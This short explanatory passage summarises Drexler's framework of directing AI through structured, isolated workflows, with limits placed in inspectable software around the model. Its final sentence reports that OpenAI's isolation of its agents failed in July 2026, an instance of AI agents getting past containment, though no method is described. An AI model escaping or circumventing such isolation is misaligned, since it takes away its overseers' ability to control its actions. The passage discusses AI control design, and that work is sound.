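Drexler's later synthesis, *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, relies less on narrow networks. It describes intelligence as a resource that people can direct through structured workflows, without autonomous agents that pursue their own agendas. For example, a general model with no internet access might translate one document, and a separate copy might check the result. The limits would lie in the software around the model, which developers can inspect more easily than its weights. But those limits would have to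 withstand everything the model can do, including abilities that the job doesn't need. OpenAI's isolation of its agents failed to do this in July 2026.
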